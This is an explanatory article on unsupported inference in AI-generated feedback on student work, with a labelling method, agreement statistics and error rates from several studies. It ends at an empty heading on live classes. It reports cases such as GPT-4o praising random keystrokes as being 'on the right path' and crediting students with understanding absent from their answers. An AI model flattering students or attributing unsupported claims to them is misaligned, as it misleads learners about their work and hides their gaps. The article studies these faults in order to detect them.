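# Unsupported inference in AI-generated feedback: checking comments against what the student wrote

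## What unsupported inference in feedback is

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services, now comment on student work such as short science answers, essays, project reports, exam solutions and code. A teacher or learning platform gives the work to the model, which returns a paragraph or two on what the student did well, what is missing and what to try next. Some of these comments credit or fault the student for things that are not in the work. For example, one middle-school student answered a science question with the five words "this shows how it dissolves". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, replied that the student was "beginning to consider" what happens when candy dissolves in water at different temperatures, although the student had not mentioned temperature.

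Guo, Latif and colleagues (2024) report this case in *Using Generative AI and Multi-Agents to Provide Automatic Feedback*, where they test whether a second AI model can catch and revise such comments. The question concerned three dishes of water, one cool, one at room temperature and one hot, with a red-coated chocolate candy in each. Students had to use a model to describe how the transfer of thermal energy affects the motion of particles. Under the rubric (the criteria for judging answers), an answer was "Proficient" if it was a meaningful sentence and stated that the particles of water and dye move faster when the water is hotter or receives heat. All other answers were "Beginning".

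The researchers put all of this into a prompt, the text that a model receives before it writes. The prompt told GPT-4o to act as a middle-school science teacher and gave it a task, the question, the rubric, the student's answer and the learning goals for the topic. It ended with criteria for good feedback, which had to explain the aim of the question, name a strength and an area for improvement, suggest further learning, be encouraging and stay under 300 words. GPT-4o was the generator, the model that writes the feedback comment. Teaching platforms work in much the same way. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, studied one called StudyLabs during a mock statistics exam in Munich. For each exercise, it sent GPT-4 the task, the instructor's correct answer, the scoring guidelines and the student's solution.

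This basic design has no step that compares the finished sentences with the student's words. The temperatures in GPT-4o's reply appeared in the prompt only as part of the question. When a model is given the question, the rubric and the ideal answer along with a five-word response, most of the material it can use to write a plausible sentence about the student is not the student's. The template also called for a strength in every comment, whatever the answer was like. Guo and colleagues did not test either explanation, but both fit the example.

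An unsupported inference is a statement in feedback about the student's work or understanding for which the work gives no sufficient evidence. Guo and colleagues call this over-inference. They define it as drawing conclusions that one cannot "reasonably" infer from the response, but their raters used a stricter standard, looking for conclusions that one could not "directly" infer from it. Teachers routinely infer things that students don't state, and the word "sufficient" leaves room for that.

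Whether an inference is unsupported also depends on what counts as the student's work. The students had to construct a model and describe it, so the "this" in "this shows how it dissolves" probably refers to a drawing. A teacher looking at a drawing of three dishes at three temperatures might well defend GPT-4o's sentence. But Guo and colleagues give only the written words as the response, and those words don't support the sentence.

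Each claim in a comment should be judged separately, a claim being the smallest part that can be supported or unsupported on its own. GPT-4o's reply, for example, accurately quoted the student's five words, then added an unsupported remark about temperatures. A comment is grounded when a reader can trace every claim it makes about the student's work back to that work.

### Contradictions, additions and the code font

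An unsupported claim is either a contradiction, which the student's work shows to be false, or an unverifiable addition, which the work neither supports nor refutes. Jia, Cui and colleagues made this distinction in *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments*, a study of feedback on software project reports from a graduate course. They describe feedback generation as Y = F(X, C), where F is the model, X is the student's work, C is a set of desired properties such as length, and Y is the feedback. They count Y as hallucinated, the usual word for fluent model output that departs from its source, if it contradicts X or cannot be verified from X.

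Their example of a contradiction is a comment that the work lacks a test plan when the student supplied one. Their example of an unverifiable addition is a complaint about small text in the student's screenshots, written by a model that received no images. The technical literature calls a contradiction an intrinsic hallucination and an unverifiable addition an extrinsic one, but the labels are not used consistently. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies on the risks of language models in education, sorts errors by cause. It uses "intrinsic" for errors that come from gaps in the model's own knowledge and "extrinsic" for errors that come from misreading the prompt. The comment about the missing test plan is intrinsic under the first scheme but could be extrinsic under the second, if the model misread the prompt.

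Suggestions need careful checking because they can imply claims without stating them. In the study by Jia and colleagues, one generated comment recommended a better structure, "such as a table of contents", for a report that already had one. The comment contradicts the work because it implies that the table of contents is missing. The researchers also classed a recommendation to include mock-ups of the proposed changes as an unverifiable addition, because they judged it irrelevant. That label is harder to accept. If the report has no mock-ups, the suggestion may be useless, but it makes no false or unsupported claim about what the student did.

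Checkers also have to handle the two kinds differently. A checker can expose a contradiction by pointing to the passage that refutes the claim. To identify an unverifiable addition, the checker has to search the whole work and find no support for it, so the result depends on how much of the work the checker has. The judges in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) rejected comments that cited outside facts that could not be confirmed from the essay, though nothing showed those facts to be false. They also rejected comments in which human teachers correctly noted that a student's claim conflicted with an earlier one, because the judges had only an excerpt and the conflict was visible only in the full essay.

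Faithfulness and factuality can differ for a similar reason. A comment is faithful if it agrees with the text the model was given, and factual if it agrees with the world. One comment on a project report praised it as a design document but said the code would have been better in a larger font. Jia and colleagues checked the report and found that the code was in small type, but the model had received only the report's text, with no information about fonts. The comment was factual but unfaithful, and they counted it as an unverifiable addition.

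A student who received that comment would have no complaint, since the advice was sound. It is still a fault for someone building the system, because the model had no way to distinguish small type from large and could as easily have written the same comment about a report in large type. Checking only whether comments are true will pass lucky guesses like this one and reveal little about how accurate later comments will be.

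The reverse also happens. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Steven Swanson (2026), an engineering teacher, reports that the tool he built took points off a few times for work that was on the page, nearly always because a screenshot was cropped or the handwriting was too faint for the tool to read. Students came to him, and he gave the points back. A comment that the cropped part was missing would have been faithful to the image but false about the student's work. Anyone who measures faithfulness should therefore check whether the model's input left out any of that work.

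### Praise, subject matter and grades

Over-praise is praise that the student's performance does not warrant. In the clearest case from the experiment by Guo and colleagues, a student typed "erljhfgefb,jkh", and GPT-4o replied that it was great that the student had attempted to respond and that they were on the right path to understanding the concepts. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), a study of feedback in higher education, reports that 47 to 57% of the models' comments to students with scores of 0 to 2 contained praise, compared with 22.6% of the instructors' comments. Some of that praise may have been deserved, since a poor answer can have a good sentence in it. The tone of the models' comments also hardly varied with the grade, so a student could not have judged from it how serious the problem was.

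Overly generous praise and unsupported inference are different faults, though they can overlap. "Well done!" makes no claim about what the student wrote, so the only objection to it is that it is too generous. "You're on the right path" is a claim about the student's progress, and an answer made up of random letters gives no evidence for it.

Feedback can also contain errors about the subject being taught. In the Munich exam, GPT-4 sometimes explained an ordinal variable, whose categories have an order, as if it were nominal, with unordered categories. This misinforms the student about statistics but attributes nothing to them. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) includes this distinction in a scheme for reviewing feedback, in which a comment may conflict with the submission or the assignment, with itself, or with the facts of the discipline. Checking a comment against the student's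 text can reveal the first kind of conflict but not the last, which has to be checked against a textbook.

A model can report a student's answer accurately and still judge it wrongly. One exam task asked for the meaning of a regression coefficient of 0.3021. Ten students correctly answered that each additional euro of household income goes with 0.3021 euros more spending on vacations. GPT-4 marked these answers wrong and gave the figure as 30 cents, very likely because the sample solution contained "30 cents", as Herklotz and colleagues note. A model can also give the right verdict while misstating what the student wrote. The answer "This shows how it dissolves" contains neither of the rubric's statements about particles, so the "Beginning" level is correct even if the accompanying comment credits the student with those statements.

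Outright inventions in feedback can be about anything, including the task or the student. On a question about dog and cat ownership, GPT-4 mentioned birds and fishes, which is an error about the task. Another comment told a student that they had responded correctly to the survey and "coordinated with the disability support services". The researchers could not work out where that sentence came from. It is still an unsupported claim about the student, though too odd to mislead many people.

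A single comment often contains several faults. A third student in the experiment by Guo and colleagues wrote that the red particle does not dissolve as much in cold water, dissolves a fair amount at room temperature and almost fully dissolves in hot water. GPT-4o described this accurately, then added that it showed the student understood that thermal energy has an effect on particle movement, and ended with "Well done!" The student had described what was visible in the dishes but not the particle motion that explains it, which the question was testing. The comment therefore credited the student with the idea missing from the answer and congratulated them on it.

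### What is known about harm to students

Unsupported inference matters because it can mislead students about what to do next. The education researchers John Hattie and Helen Timperley say good feedback answers three questions for the student: where am I going, how am I going, and where to next? Both Guo and colleagues and Herklotz and colleagues adopt this account. Claims about the student's work help answer the second question, and the advice on what to do next depends on them. A student wrongly told that they understand the link between heat and particle motion has little reason to go back to it, so the gap stays hidden. Another who is wrongly told that their report lacks a test plan may spend an evening rewriting a section that was fine.

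Students do act on such comments. One of Swanson's students redid and resubmitted an assignment because of an encouraging comment that, unknown to the student, no teacher had seen. That comment was accurate, but an inaccurate one might also have led the student to redo the work and make the wrong changes.

Students can probably recover from false blame more easily than from false credit. They know what they handed in and can look for the test plan themselves, though they lose some time and some trust in the system. They would find it much harder to check a claim about what they understand, because they would need the missing knowledge to notice that they lack it. Herklotz and colleagues make a related distinction between errors that students will notice and be annoyed by, and "silent" errors in convincing prose.

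The claim that unsupported inference harms students has not yet been tested directly. Guo and colleagues maintain that over-inference misleads students and distorts their view of themselves, but they rated comments without following any students who read them, and they leave the effect on learning in real classrooms to future work. For over-praise, they rely on older research, including a study in which children who felt over-praised by their parents did worse at school and had more symptoms of depression. That study shows only a correlation, and it concerns praise from parents. Qian and colleagues also warn that hallucinated feedback can shape students' understanding of their performance and what they do next, but they developed their system on synthetic submissions. A direct experiment would give some students comments that misdescribe their work and others accurate comments, then compare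 what each group learns. The studies that measured effects on students varied something other than the accuracy of the comments.

The closest evidence on unsupported inference comes from a study of incorrect marks. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues had students in an introductory programming course describe pieces of Python code in plain English. An automatic grader marked each answer right or wrong and showed sample answers. To produce enough grading errors, the researchers set the grader to mark every answer to some questions right and every answer to others wrong. Students later answered slightly altered versions of the questions. The analysis covered 29 people in interviews and 36 in an online survey. In the interviews, students who had given a wrong answer had an estimated 28.8% chance of answering correctly later if it had been marked right, compared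 with 40.3% if it had been marked wrong. In the survey, the figures were 16.3% and 37.2%. Many participants skimmed or skipped the sample answers after being marked right, and even those who read them were less inclined to admit a mistake.

Marking right answers "wrong" clearly did damage only in the survey, where the chance of a correct later answer dropped from 67.0% to 36.3%. The researchers suspect that explaining their thinking aloud protected the interviewees. The study supports the fear about false credit, but the researchers could not randomly assign students to write wrong answers, so the figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences. The study also tested marks, which are cruder than comments.

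There is evidence that students believe incorrect comments. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), programming students had trouble telling whether ChatGPT's feedback on code was correct unless both the feedback and the code were simple, and some believed ChatGPT when it wrongly reported faults. Many of those who judged correctly had run the code, which is not possible with an essay. The study did not establish what the students went on to learn.

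In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) found that most learners struggled to detect a chatbot's factual errors about the subject, even with reading materials and the internet at hand, and that undetected errors harmed learning and confidence. According to Stevens News, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, and those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% in the group without errors.

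Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to mathematics feedback that was always accurate, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still gained more than those who got none, though they were more confused and took longer. The tests before and after used identical questions, which makes gains easier to achieve. The researchers' explanation is that learners noticed the errors and worked harder. This is less likely to happen when feedback credits students with understanding they lack, because they have no reason to check the comment.

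## Judging one comment against the student's text

To judge a comment by hand, a labeller splits it into claims, sorts the claims by kind, looks for words in the student's text that support each one, and gives each a label. A second person then labels a sample of the claims without seeing the first person's answers. This is slow, but developers need the labels to test whether an automatic check works.

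Suppose a student hands in two sentences: "Plants need light. The one in the cupboard died." The student then receives this feedback: "You wrote that the plant in the cupboard died, so you understand photosynthesis. You did not say what plants use light for. Your experiment was well controlled. Now relabel your graph."

The labeller needs both what the student submitted and the text the model received, since the two can differ, as they did with the cropped screenshots in Swanson's class.

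### Splitting the comment

Researchers often give a whole sentence one label, which cannot show that part of the sentence is wrong and part is fair. Jia and colleagues labeled 1,430 sentences of generated feedback on project reports this way. One sentence began "It is not clear what the changes are" and went on to ask for a more detailed description. The report did list the changes, though without much detail, so the complaint was wrong but the request was fair.

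*SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection of student essays and instructors' feedback that includes rules for splitting comments. It contains 371 essays by 155 students from writing courses in one university's English department. Many essays went through several drafts, so the collection has 564 drafts in all, with 8,240 annotations by instructors. To compare instructors' comments with generated ones, the researchers divide both into feedback units, which are self-contained statements about one specific aspect of the student's writing.

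Annotators put a mark wherever the comment moves to a new aspect, even in the middle of a sentence. "This is well-written, but try to make it more concise" becomes two units, with the break before "but". An explanation or example stays in the same unit as the point it supports. Two graduate students independently split more than 50 comments, some written by instructors and some by models. Their boundaries matched with an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 means every boundary coincided. A second measure slides a ten-word window along the text and counts the boundaries each split has inside it. The counts differed at about 7% of positions.

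These units are still too large for checking claims. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues acknowledge that "this paragraph is detailed and smooth" is one unit with two claims. In one of their samples, a single unit combines praise for showing how a drill caught the writer's interest with a suggestion to say why it did. The praise depends on what the essay contains, while the suggestion implies that something is missing. A labeller can start with such units and keep splitting them until no claim could be partly true and partly false.

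By that test, the first sentence about the plant has to be split into two claims, because the student did write that the plant died but may or may not understand photosynthesis. The comment therefore has four sentences and five claims. Splitting can also go too far. Dividing "the plant in the cupboard died" into three claims (there was a plant, it was in a cupboard, it died) would add two easy successes to the count. A plain report is better left whole unless one of its details is in doubt.

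SEFORA uses its units to compare a model's feedback with an instructor's, not to check it against the student's text. The researchers score each pair of instructor and model units from 0 to 4 for similarity, then find the best one-to-one matching between the two sets. None of the 74 combinations of model and prompt settings they tested scored above 0.4 out of 1. This result reflects differences in priorities, because a model loses points for a true remark that the instructor chose not to make, just as it does for an invented one. The score therefore doesn't measure how many claims are unsupported.

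### What each kind of claim needs

*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) sorts comments by what the instructor is attending to, with types such as praise, mistakes, clarification and elaboration. For checking comments against the student's text, it is more useful to sort them by what would make their claims true.

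Comments that report what the student wrote are the simplest to judge. "You wrote that the plant in the cupboard died" is supported only if a passage in the student's text has that meaning, in any wording. The labeller should also check that the student was asserting it, since students sometimes quote other people or describe views that they go on to reject.

To confirm that something is missing, the labeller has to read the whole text, because the comment is wrong if even one sentence supplies it. The AI judges in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* accepted some comments that said something was missing when it was elsewhere in the essay. A person who reads only the paragraphs around the passage in question can make the same mistake. The student may also have included the item under another name, such as a test plan headed "How we checked it".

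File conversion can make a claim of absence false. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues found that simple extraction from their PDF essays could mix headers and footers into the text and scramble the paragraph breaks. They tried having a language model restore the paragraphs, but it added and dropped words, so they wrote a rule-based converter that keeps every character of the body text. Even a perfect text converter will leave out graphs and any table pasted in as a picture, so a model that receives only the converted text may tell the student that the report contains no data. The labeller should therefore check claims of absence against the original file.

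To check a judgement of quality, the labeller needs a standard as well as a passage to apply it to. "Well controlled" has a fairly definite meaning for an experiment with plants: they had the same water, soil and warmth, and only the light differed. The labeller can look for a passage about those conditions. Two good readers may disagree about whether something is "vivid", so the labeller can check only the facts behind that judgement. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, one teacher wrote, "I love that you stay in contact with the library," and the AI judges often marked down personal remarks like this. The teacher's pleasure needs no evidence, but the essay must say that the student stays in contact with the library.

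When a comment makes a claim about the student's understanding of an idea, the labeller should look for places where the student uses the idea, for instance to explain something or work out a new case. A correct fact or a technical term is weaker evidence, since students can repeat either without understanding it.

Effort and character are even harder to judge from a single text. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o told the student who typed random letters that the response showed they were "engaging with the problem", and encouraged them to keep up their "effort and curiosity". Nothing in the letters shows curiosity. Length is not a reliable sign of effort either, since a student may spend an hour on a short answer or copy a long one. Earlier drafts help a little. SEFORA has two or three drafts for 151 of its essays, so a labeller could check a comment such as "you rewrote your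 opening". The drafts would show that the text changed, but the labeller would still have to guess how hard the student tried.

When advice implies a claim about the work, the labeller should write that claim out separately. "Relabel your graph" implies that there is a graph and that its labels need changing. "Read the chapter on photosynthesis" implies almost nothing about what the student wrote, so the labeller can leave it out of the count.

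### Finding the span and choosing a label

For each claim, the labeller copies the evidence span, the student's words that the claim is based on. SEFORA shows one way to store such links between comments and text. Its 5,684 inline annotations, about ten per draft, include highlights, sticky notes and strikeouts. The researchers store each highlight with the exact words the instructor marked and the words on either side, because a short phrase can occur more than once in an essay. A sticky note in a PDF has only a position on the page, so the converter looks for the text near that position and inserts the note there.

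An instructor's highlight shows where a comment belongs, but it doesn't always cover all the evidence for the comment. If an instructor highlights a sentence on page three and writes that it contradicts the introduction, the labeller should copy both the sentence and the part of the introduction it is said to contradict. If a comment says something is missing, there is nothing to copy, so the labeller should note how much of the work they searched.

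The basic labels are "supported", "contradiction" and "unverifiable addition". A fourth label, "cannot tell", is useful when part of the submission is unavailable. The labels apply to the comment about the plant as follows.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence in the student's text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cupboard plant died | Report | "The one in the cupboard died" | Supported |
| You understand photosynthesis | Understanding | None; "Plants need light" is a fact that a student can know without it | Unverifiable addition |
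| You did not say what plants use light for | Absence | Neither sentence mentions it | Supported |
| Your experiment was well controlled | Quality | None; there is nothing about the conditions | Unverifiable addition |
| Relabel your graph | Advice that presupposes a graph | None | Contradiction |

The last label is right only if the two sentences are the whole submission. If the student might have drawn a graph on a separate sheet, the right label is "cannot tell" until someone finds the sheet.

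Three of the comment's five claims (60%) are unsupported. Three of its four sentences contain an unsupported claim, because the first sentence combines a supported claim with an unsupported one. If the unit is the whole message, the count is one out of one. Removing the claims about photosynthesis and the experiment would make the comment much better, but the message count would stay the same because an unsupported claim would remain. Published rates use different units, so readers need to check which unit each study counted before comparing studies.

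### How far a teacher may infer

A teacher could fairly object that limiting comments to what the student wrote is too strict. A wrong answer may come from a careless slip, a misconception or a missing piece of knowledge, and each calls for different help. A teacher who only repeats the student's words can't choose which help to give. *Knowing What Students Know* (2001), a National Research Council report on the design of educational assessment, discusses assessment as reasoning from evidence. On that view, teachers are supposed to make inferences, provided the evidence is strong enough to support them.

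Experienced teachers also attribute reasoning to students that the students didn't state. Even and Wallach, in *On Student Observation and Student Assessment*, describe Ruth, an elementary school teacher with 11 years' experience, who watched two fourth-grade girls work on a problem. They had to explain why 15 children cannot be divided into two groups with four fewer children in one than in the other. The girls answered that it was impossible because 15 is odd and 4 is even. Ruth reported them as saying that an even number taken from an odd number leaves an odd number, which doesn't divide by 2.

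The girls had not said that. They may have been thinking of the subtraction, as Ruth believed, or have grasped the general rule that the total has to be even. But the question stated that the task had no solution, and the girls could have combined that with two facts they knew about 15 and 4, without any argument connecting them. Ruth had earlier solved the problem by subtraction, then shortened her solution to "15 is odd and 4 is even". When she heard the short version from the girls, she seems to have filled in the rest. A model with the ideal answer in its prompt is in a similar position, although its errors may have a different cause.

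Wallach, in *Teachers hearing and interpretation of students talk and action*, calls it over-hearing when a teacher hears things that the students did not say. Under-hearing is when the teacher misses some of what they said or did, which causes false claims that something is missing.

Even and Wallach argue that teachers always hear students through their own knowledge, beliefs and expectations, and that a fully accurate understanding is not a realistic goal. If they are right, labellers can't judge a comment from the student's words alone either. But they don't conclude that all interpretations are equally good, and they think teachers can learn to listen better. A labeller can accept their argument and still ask whether the student's words favour the comment's reading over other plausible ones. The girls' words don't favour the reading in "you understand why the difference is odd", so that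 comment is unsupported, but "you noticed that 15 is odd and 4 is even" is fine.

Some inferences pass the same test. "You seem to be saying that the plant died because it had no light" goes beyond the two sentences, since the student never wrote "because", but it passes because it is hard to see why else the student would have put the second sentence after the first. "You understand photosynthesis" fails because a student who knew only that plants die in the dark could have written the same thing.

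A diagnosis is more reasonable when several answers support it. In an algebra class that Even and Wallach describe, a pupil turned 5m + 2 into 7m, and later in the lesson someone gave 12b for 3 + 2b + 7. One such answer might be a slip. If the same pupil gave both, a teacher could reasonably say that the pupil adds numbers and letters together. The evidence needed also depends on how much harm a mistaken diagnosis would do, which is little if it leads only to one extra practice question.

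Refusing to infer a student's reasoning can lead a teacher to reject sound work. Ahuva, a teacher with 20 years' experience, asked her class to find a number when three fifths of it is 12. A pupil called Ron doubled 12 to get 24, divided 24 by 6 to get 4, and subtracted 4 from 24 to get 20. The answer was right, but Ahuva couldn't follow the method and marked it wrong. Other teachers worked out a valid explanation for it, but she thought it was too complicated for him. Ron's written work had left his reasoning unclear, but he explained it in a short interview with Ahuva. He said that if 12 is three fifths, then 24 is six fifths, so one fifth is 4 and subtracting it from 24 leaves the whole.

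### Hedges and questions

A hedge changes what the teacher is claiming. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* gives this example of an interpretive comment: "I think you're arguing here that legalization would reduce crime." The teacher claims only to have read the essay that way, so a passage that makes the reading plausible is enough to support the comment, even if it doesn't prove the reading correct. The student can reply that they meant something else.

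A hedged comment still needs some evidence in the student's text. If the student had typed random letters, "You may be starting to understand photosynthesis" would be as unsupported as the unhedged version. GPT-4o's remark that a student was "beginning to consider" different temperatures was hedged in the same way. A labeller can ask whether anything in the text makes the hedged claim more likely to be true of this student than of any other student in the class. If nothing does, the claim is unsupported, and the hedge only makes that harder to notice.

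A question such as "What do plants use light for?" makes no claim about what the student knows, though it would be odd to ask if the text had already answered it. The instructors in SEFORA often ask the writer open questions. But questions, like advice, can contain assumptions. "Why did you give both plants the same amount of water?" assumes a second plant and a watering plan, neither of which the student mentioned.

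Asking more questions does not necessarily improve poor feedback. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, models given only the essay and the assignment asked fewer questions than teachers did. When the researchers trained two small models on teachers' comments, the share of comments containing a question rose to 41.5%, compared with 27% in the training comments. The trained models used stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?", which could pass a check for accuracy and still not help the student. A question that would suit any essay avoids unsupported inference because it hardly depends on what the student wrote. A question also resolves a doubt only if someone reads the answer, as Ahuva did.

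### Labelling a sample twice

Because "sufficient evidence" leaves room for judgement, one person's labels may reflect habits that others don't share. A second person should independently label a random sample of the claims. The two should first agree on how to split comments into claims, so that they label the same items.

The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

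κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 claims and each marks 20 as unsupported. Both mark the same 12 claims, each marks 8 that the other accepts, and both accept the remaining 72. They therefore agree on 12 + 72 = 84% of the claims. If each had placed their 20 marks at random, they would on average both have marked 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the claims and both accepted 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

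The correction matters because most claims in ordinary feedback are fine. If the second person had accepted all 100 claims without reading anything, the two would still agree on 80% of them. That looks respectable, but chance agreement would also be 80%, so kappa would be 0.

Kappa also falls when unsupported claims are rare. If each person marks only 10 claims as unsupported and 2 of those are the same, they again agree on 84 of the 100, but kappa is now about 0.11. Anyone reporting kappa should therefore include the underlying counts, so that readers can see how often the labellers agreed on which claims were unsupported.

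Jia and colleagues report a kappa of 0.693 for their two annotators' judgements of sentences. Almousa and colleagues reached 0.774 when sorting comments into their seven types, using a method worth copying. Two of the researchers independently labelled 50 instructor comments, studied their disagreements and rewrote the instructions, then repeated this with fresh samples for four rounds in all. The higher figure doesn't mean that their team was more careful, because the tasks were different.

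In the study by Guo and colleagues, two assistant professors separately coded 30% of the cases for over-praise and over-inference. The paper reports 100% agreement "after a discussion", and one of them then coded the rest alone. Discussion is a good way to settle the final labels, but the figure to report is the agreement before it, because 100% agreement afterwards shows only that the raters resolved their differences, not how many there were.

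It helps if labellers write down a reason for each label. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), which presents the DeanLLM scheme, collected 45 labelled comments with written explanations to train its reviewer models. Reasons help human labellers too. If one writes "no graph in the text" and the other writes "graph on page 2 of the PDF", they can see that they were looking at different versions of the work. If both had used the converted text, which left out the graph, they would have agreed on the wrong label.

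## Measuring how often feedback goes beyond the text

The rate of unsupported feedback is the number of unsupported items divided by the number checked. Published rates range from 0.1% to 29%. Better models account for part of that spread, but much of it comes from researchers' choices, such as which comments to check and whether to count claims, sentences or whole messages.

### Estimating a rate

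The comments to check should be a random sample of those that students will receive. Student complaints are a poor substitute, because students may react to few of the comments they get. In a live programming class described in *ClassAid* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), students could like or dislike each of the AI's messages, but they did so only 53 times for 1,107 messages.

The sample also needs the same mix of right and wrong answers as the real class. In the Munich statistics exam, Herklotz and colleagues found errors in 167 of GPT-4's 2,389 comments, or 7.0%. The students got slightly more answers wrong than right, and 137 of the errors were in comments on wrong answers, for an error rate of 11.1%. The other 30 were in comments on right answers, for a rate of 2.6%. If those two rates held in a stronger class that got only a fifth of its answers wrong, the overall rate would be 4.3%.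 In a class that got four fifths wrong, it would be 9.4%. A developer can instead sample extra wrong answers, but then has to weight each group by its share of the real class.

The share of claims that are unsupported and the share of comments with at least one such claim are both worth reporting. The share of claims is better for comparing generators, although a model can lower it by adding safe but uninformative sentences. The share of comments is closer to what a student experiences, but it rises with comment length because longer comments contain more claims that could be unsupported.

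Anyone reporting a rate should also state which labels they counted as failures and how they treated claims marked "cannot tell". Suppose a labeller checks 200 comments, finds an unsupported claim in 12 and cannot decide about another 8. The rate is 6% if none of those 8 contain an unsupported claim and 10% if all of them do, and the report should give both figures.

Even with perfect labels, a sample gives only an estimate. Wilson's formula turns a proportion p from n independent items into a 95% interval, a range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well:

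(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 12 failures in 200 comments, the interval runs from 3.5% to 10.2%. Even when a labeller finds no failures in n comments, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 200 comments with no failures are compatible with a rate of 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 comments with no failures.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but claims in the same comment rarely are. If a model misreads an answer, it may make several false claims as a result. The usual correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per comment and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same comment. With 200 comments of five claims each and a ρ of 0.2, the 1,000 claims carry about as much information as 556 independent ones.

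Faulty comments also cluster by task. In the Munich exam, 13 of the 38 tasks produced no faulty comments, while two produced at least 64 of the 167. Without those two, the rate would be under 5%. For predicting the rate on next year's exam, the sample is closer to 38 tasks than to 2,389 comments, so the formula's interval of 6.0% to 8.1% is too narrow. A simple remedy is to repeatedly draw random samples of whole tasks from the data, with repeats allowed, and see how much the rate varies across samples.

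### Rates from stored student work

In 2024, Jia and colleagues compared two feedback generators. One was BART, a small language model from Facebook, which they trained further on 434 software project reports paired with the instructor's feedback. The other was GPT-4, prompted with five such pairs as examples. Both systems commented on the same 50 reports, and two people judged every sentence of the feedback.

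The judges found 27.1% of BART's sentences unfaithful, with 16.0% contradicting the report and 11.1% adding unverifiable information. For GPT-4 the total was 23.5%, with 9.8% contradictions and 13.7% unverifiable additions. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are only of historical interest, but the study remains useful because people applied a definition that covers both contradictions and unverifiable additions.

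GPT-4's lead could be due to chance. If each system wrote 5.7 sentences per message, as BART did in a second, larger set, each rate is based on about 285 sentences. Chance alone would then typically produce a gap of about 3.6 points, which is the gap the researchers found. The evidence for a difference in contradictions is stronger, since the 6.2-point gap is a little over twice what chance would typically produce, but clustering within messages weakens both comparisons.

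GPT-4 also tended to begin with a summary of the report. Jia and colleagues point out that these summaries were accurate but didn't help students, and that they may make failures look less common than they were. In their sample message, one of the four sentences is a summary. If that proportion were typical and every summary were accurate, the failure rate among GPT-4's other sentences would be 31%, higher than BART's.

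The researchers suspect that BART learned false patterns from its training data, such as complaints that instructors often make, and repeated them where they didn't apply. They think GPT-4 wrote more irrelevant additions because it had less information about the course. BART's input limit may also have contributed. The standard version can process only 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the reports averaged 951, so the ends of the longer ones may have been cut off. BART would then report that content as missing.

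The rates for newer models are much lower. Qian and colleagues had ten models from 2025 write 200 comments each on university computing assignments, half on real students' submissions and half on synthetic imitations of them. A reviewer model then checked all 2,000 comments for the DeanLLM scheme's three kinds of conflict: with the submission or the assignment, within the comment itself, and with known facts. A misreading of the submission counts as a conflict with it.

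Out of 200 comments per model, the reviewer flagged 1 from Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.5%), 2 from GPT-4.1 (1%), 3 each from o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 4 from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5 from o4-mini, 6 each from Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and 10 from DeepSeek V3. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, had 39 comments flagged (19.5%).

With 200 comments per model, only GPT-4.1 nano was clearly worse than the others, with an interval of about 15% to 25% for its share of flagged comments. DeepSeek V3 was probably worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the order of the models with one to six flagged comments could be due to chance. Qian and colleagues warn against choosing lightweight models on cost or speed alone. Size isn't the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the other small model in their test, did as well as o3.

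These shares aren't rates of unsupported inference, because the three labels don't clearly cover additions that can't be verified. For example, "you understand photosynthesis" in the comment about the cupboard plant contradicts neither what the student wrote nor the rest of the comment, and no textbook can refute it. A strict reviewer might call it a misreading, but another could reasonably accept it. In the earlier study by Jia and colleagues, additions made up more than half of GPT-4's failures.

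The labels also cover errors unrelated to the student's work, such as a false statement about databases, and a comment can receive more than one label. Qian and colleagues report a second score that averages the three labels. That score implies that GPT-4.1 nano's 39 flagged comments received 65 labels in total, which means many of them received two or more. The published shares don't show how many comments misdescribed the submission.

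The reviewer's own errors matter most when the rates are low. It can miss an unsupported comment or raise a false alarm about a grounded one. If m is the share of bad comments it misses and f is the share of good ones it wrongly flags, then

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (1 − m − f)

Suppose the reviewer misses half of the bad comments. If it never flags a good comment, GPT-4.1's true rate is 2%. If it wrongly flags one good comment in 100, GPT-4.1's true rate is zero and both of its flagged comments were probably fine. GPT-4.1 nano's rate would be 38 or 39% in both cases. These miss and false-alarm rates are invented, but the reviewer agreed with people on these labels with a kappa of only 0.36, which leaves room for errors of that size. The reviewer was also a further-trained version of GPT-4.1, one of the ten models it was judging.

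The instructions to the tutor models probably lowered the rates too. The researchers had removed figures from the submissions and sometimes had only one of several files. They told the models this and said there was no need to comment on missing parts. That is good practice, but a system without such a warning would probably make more false claims that something is missing.

### Rates from live classes

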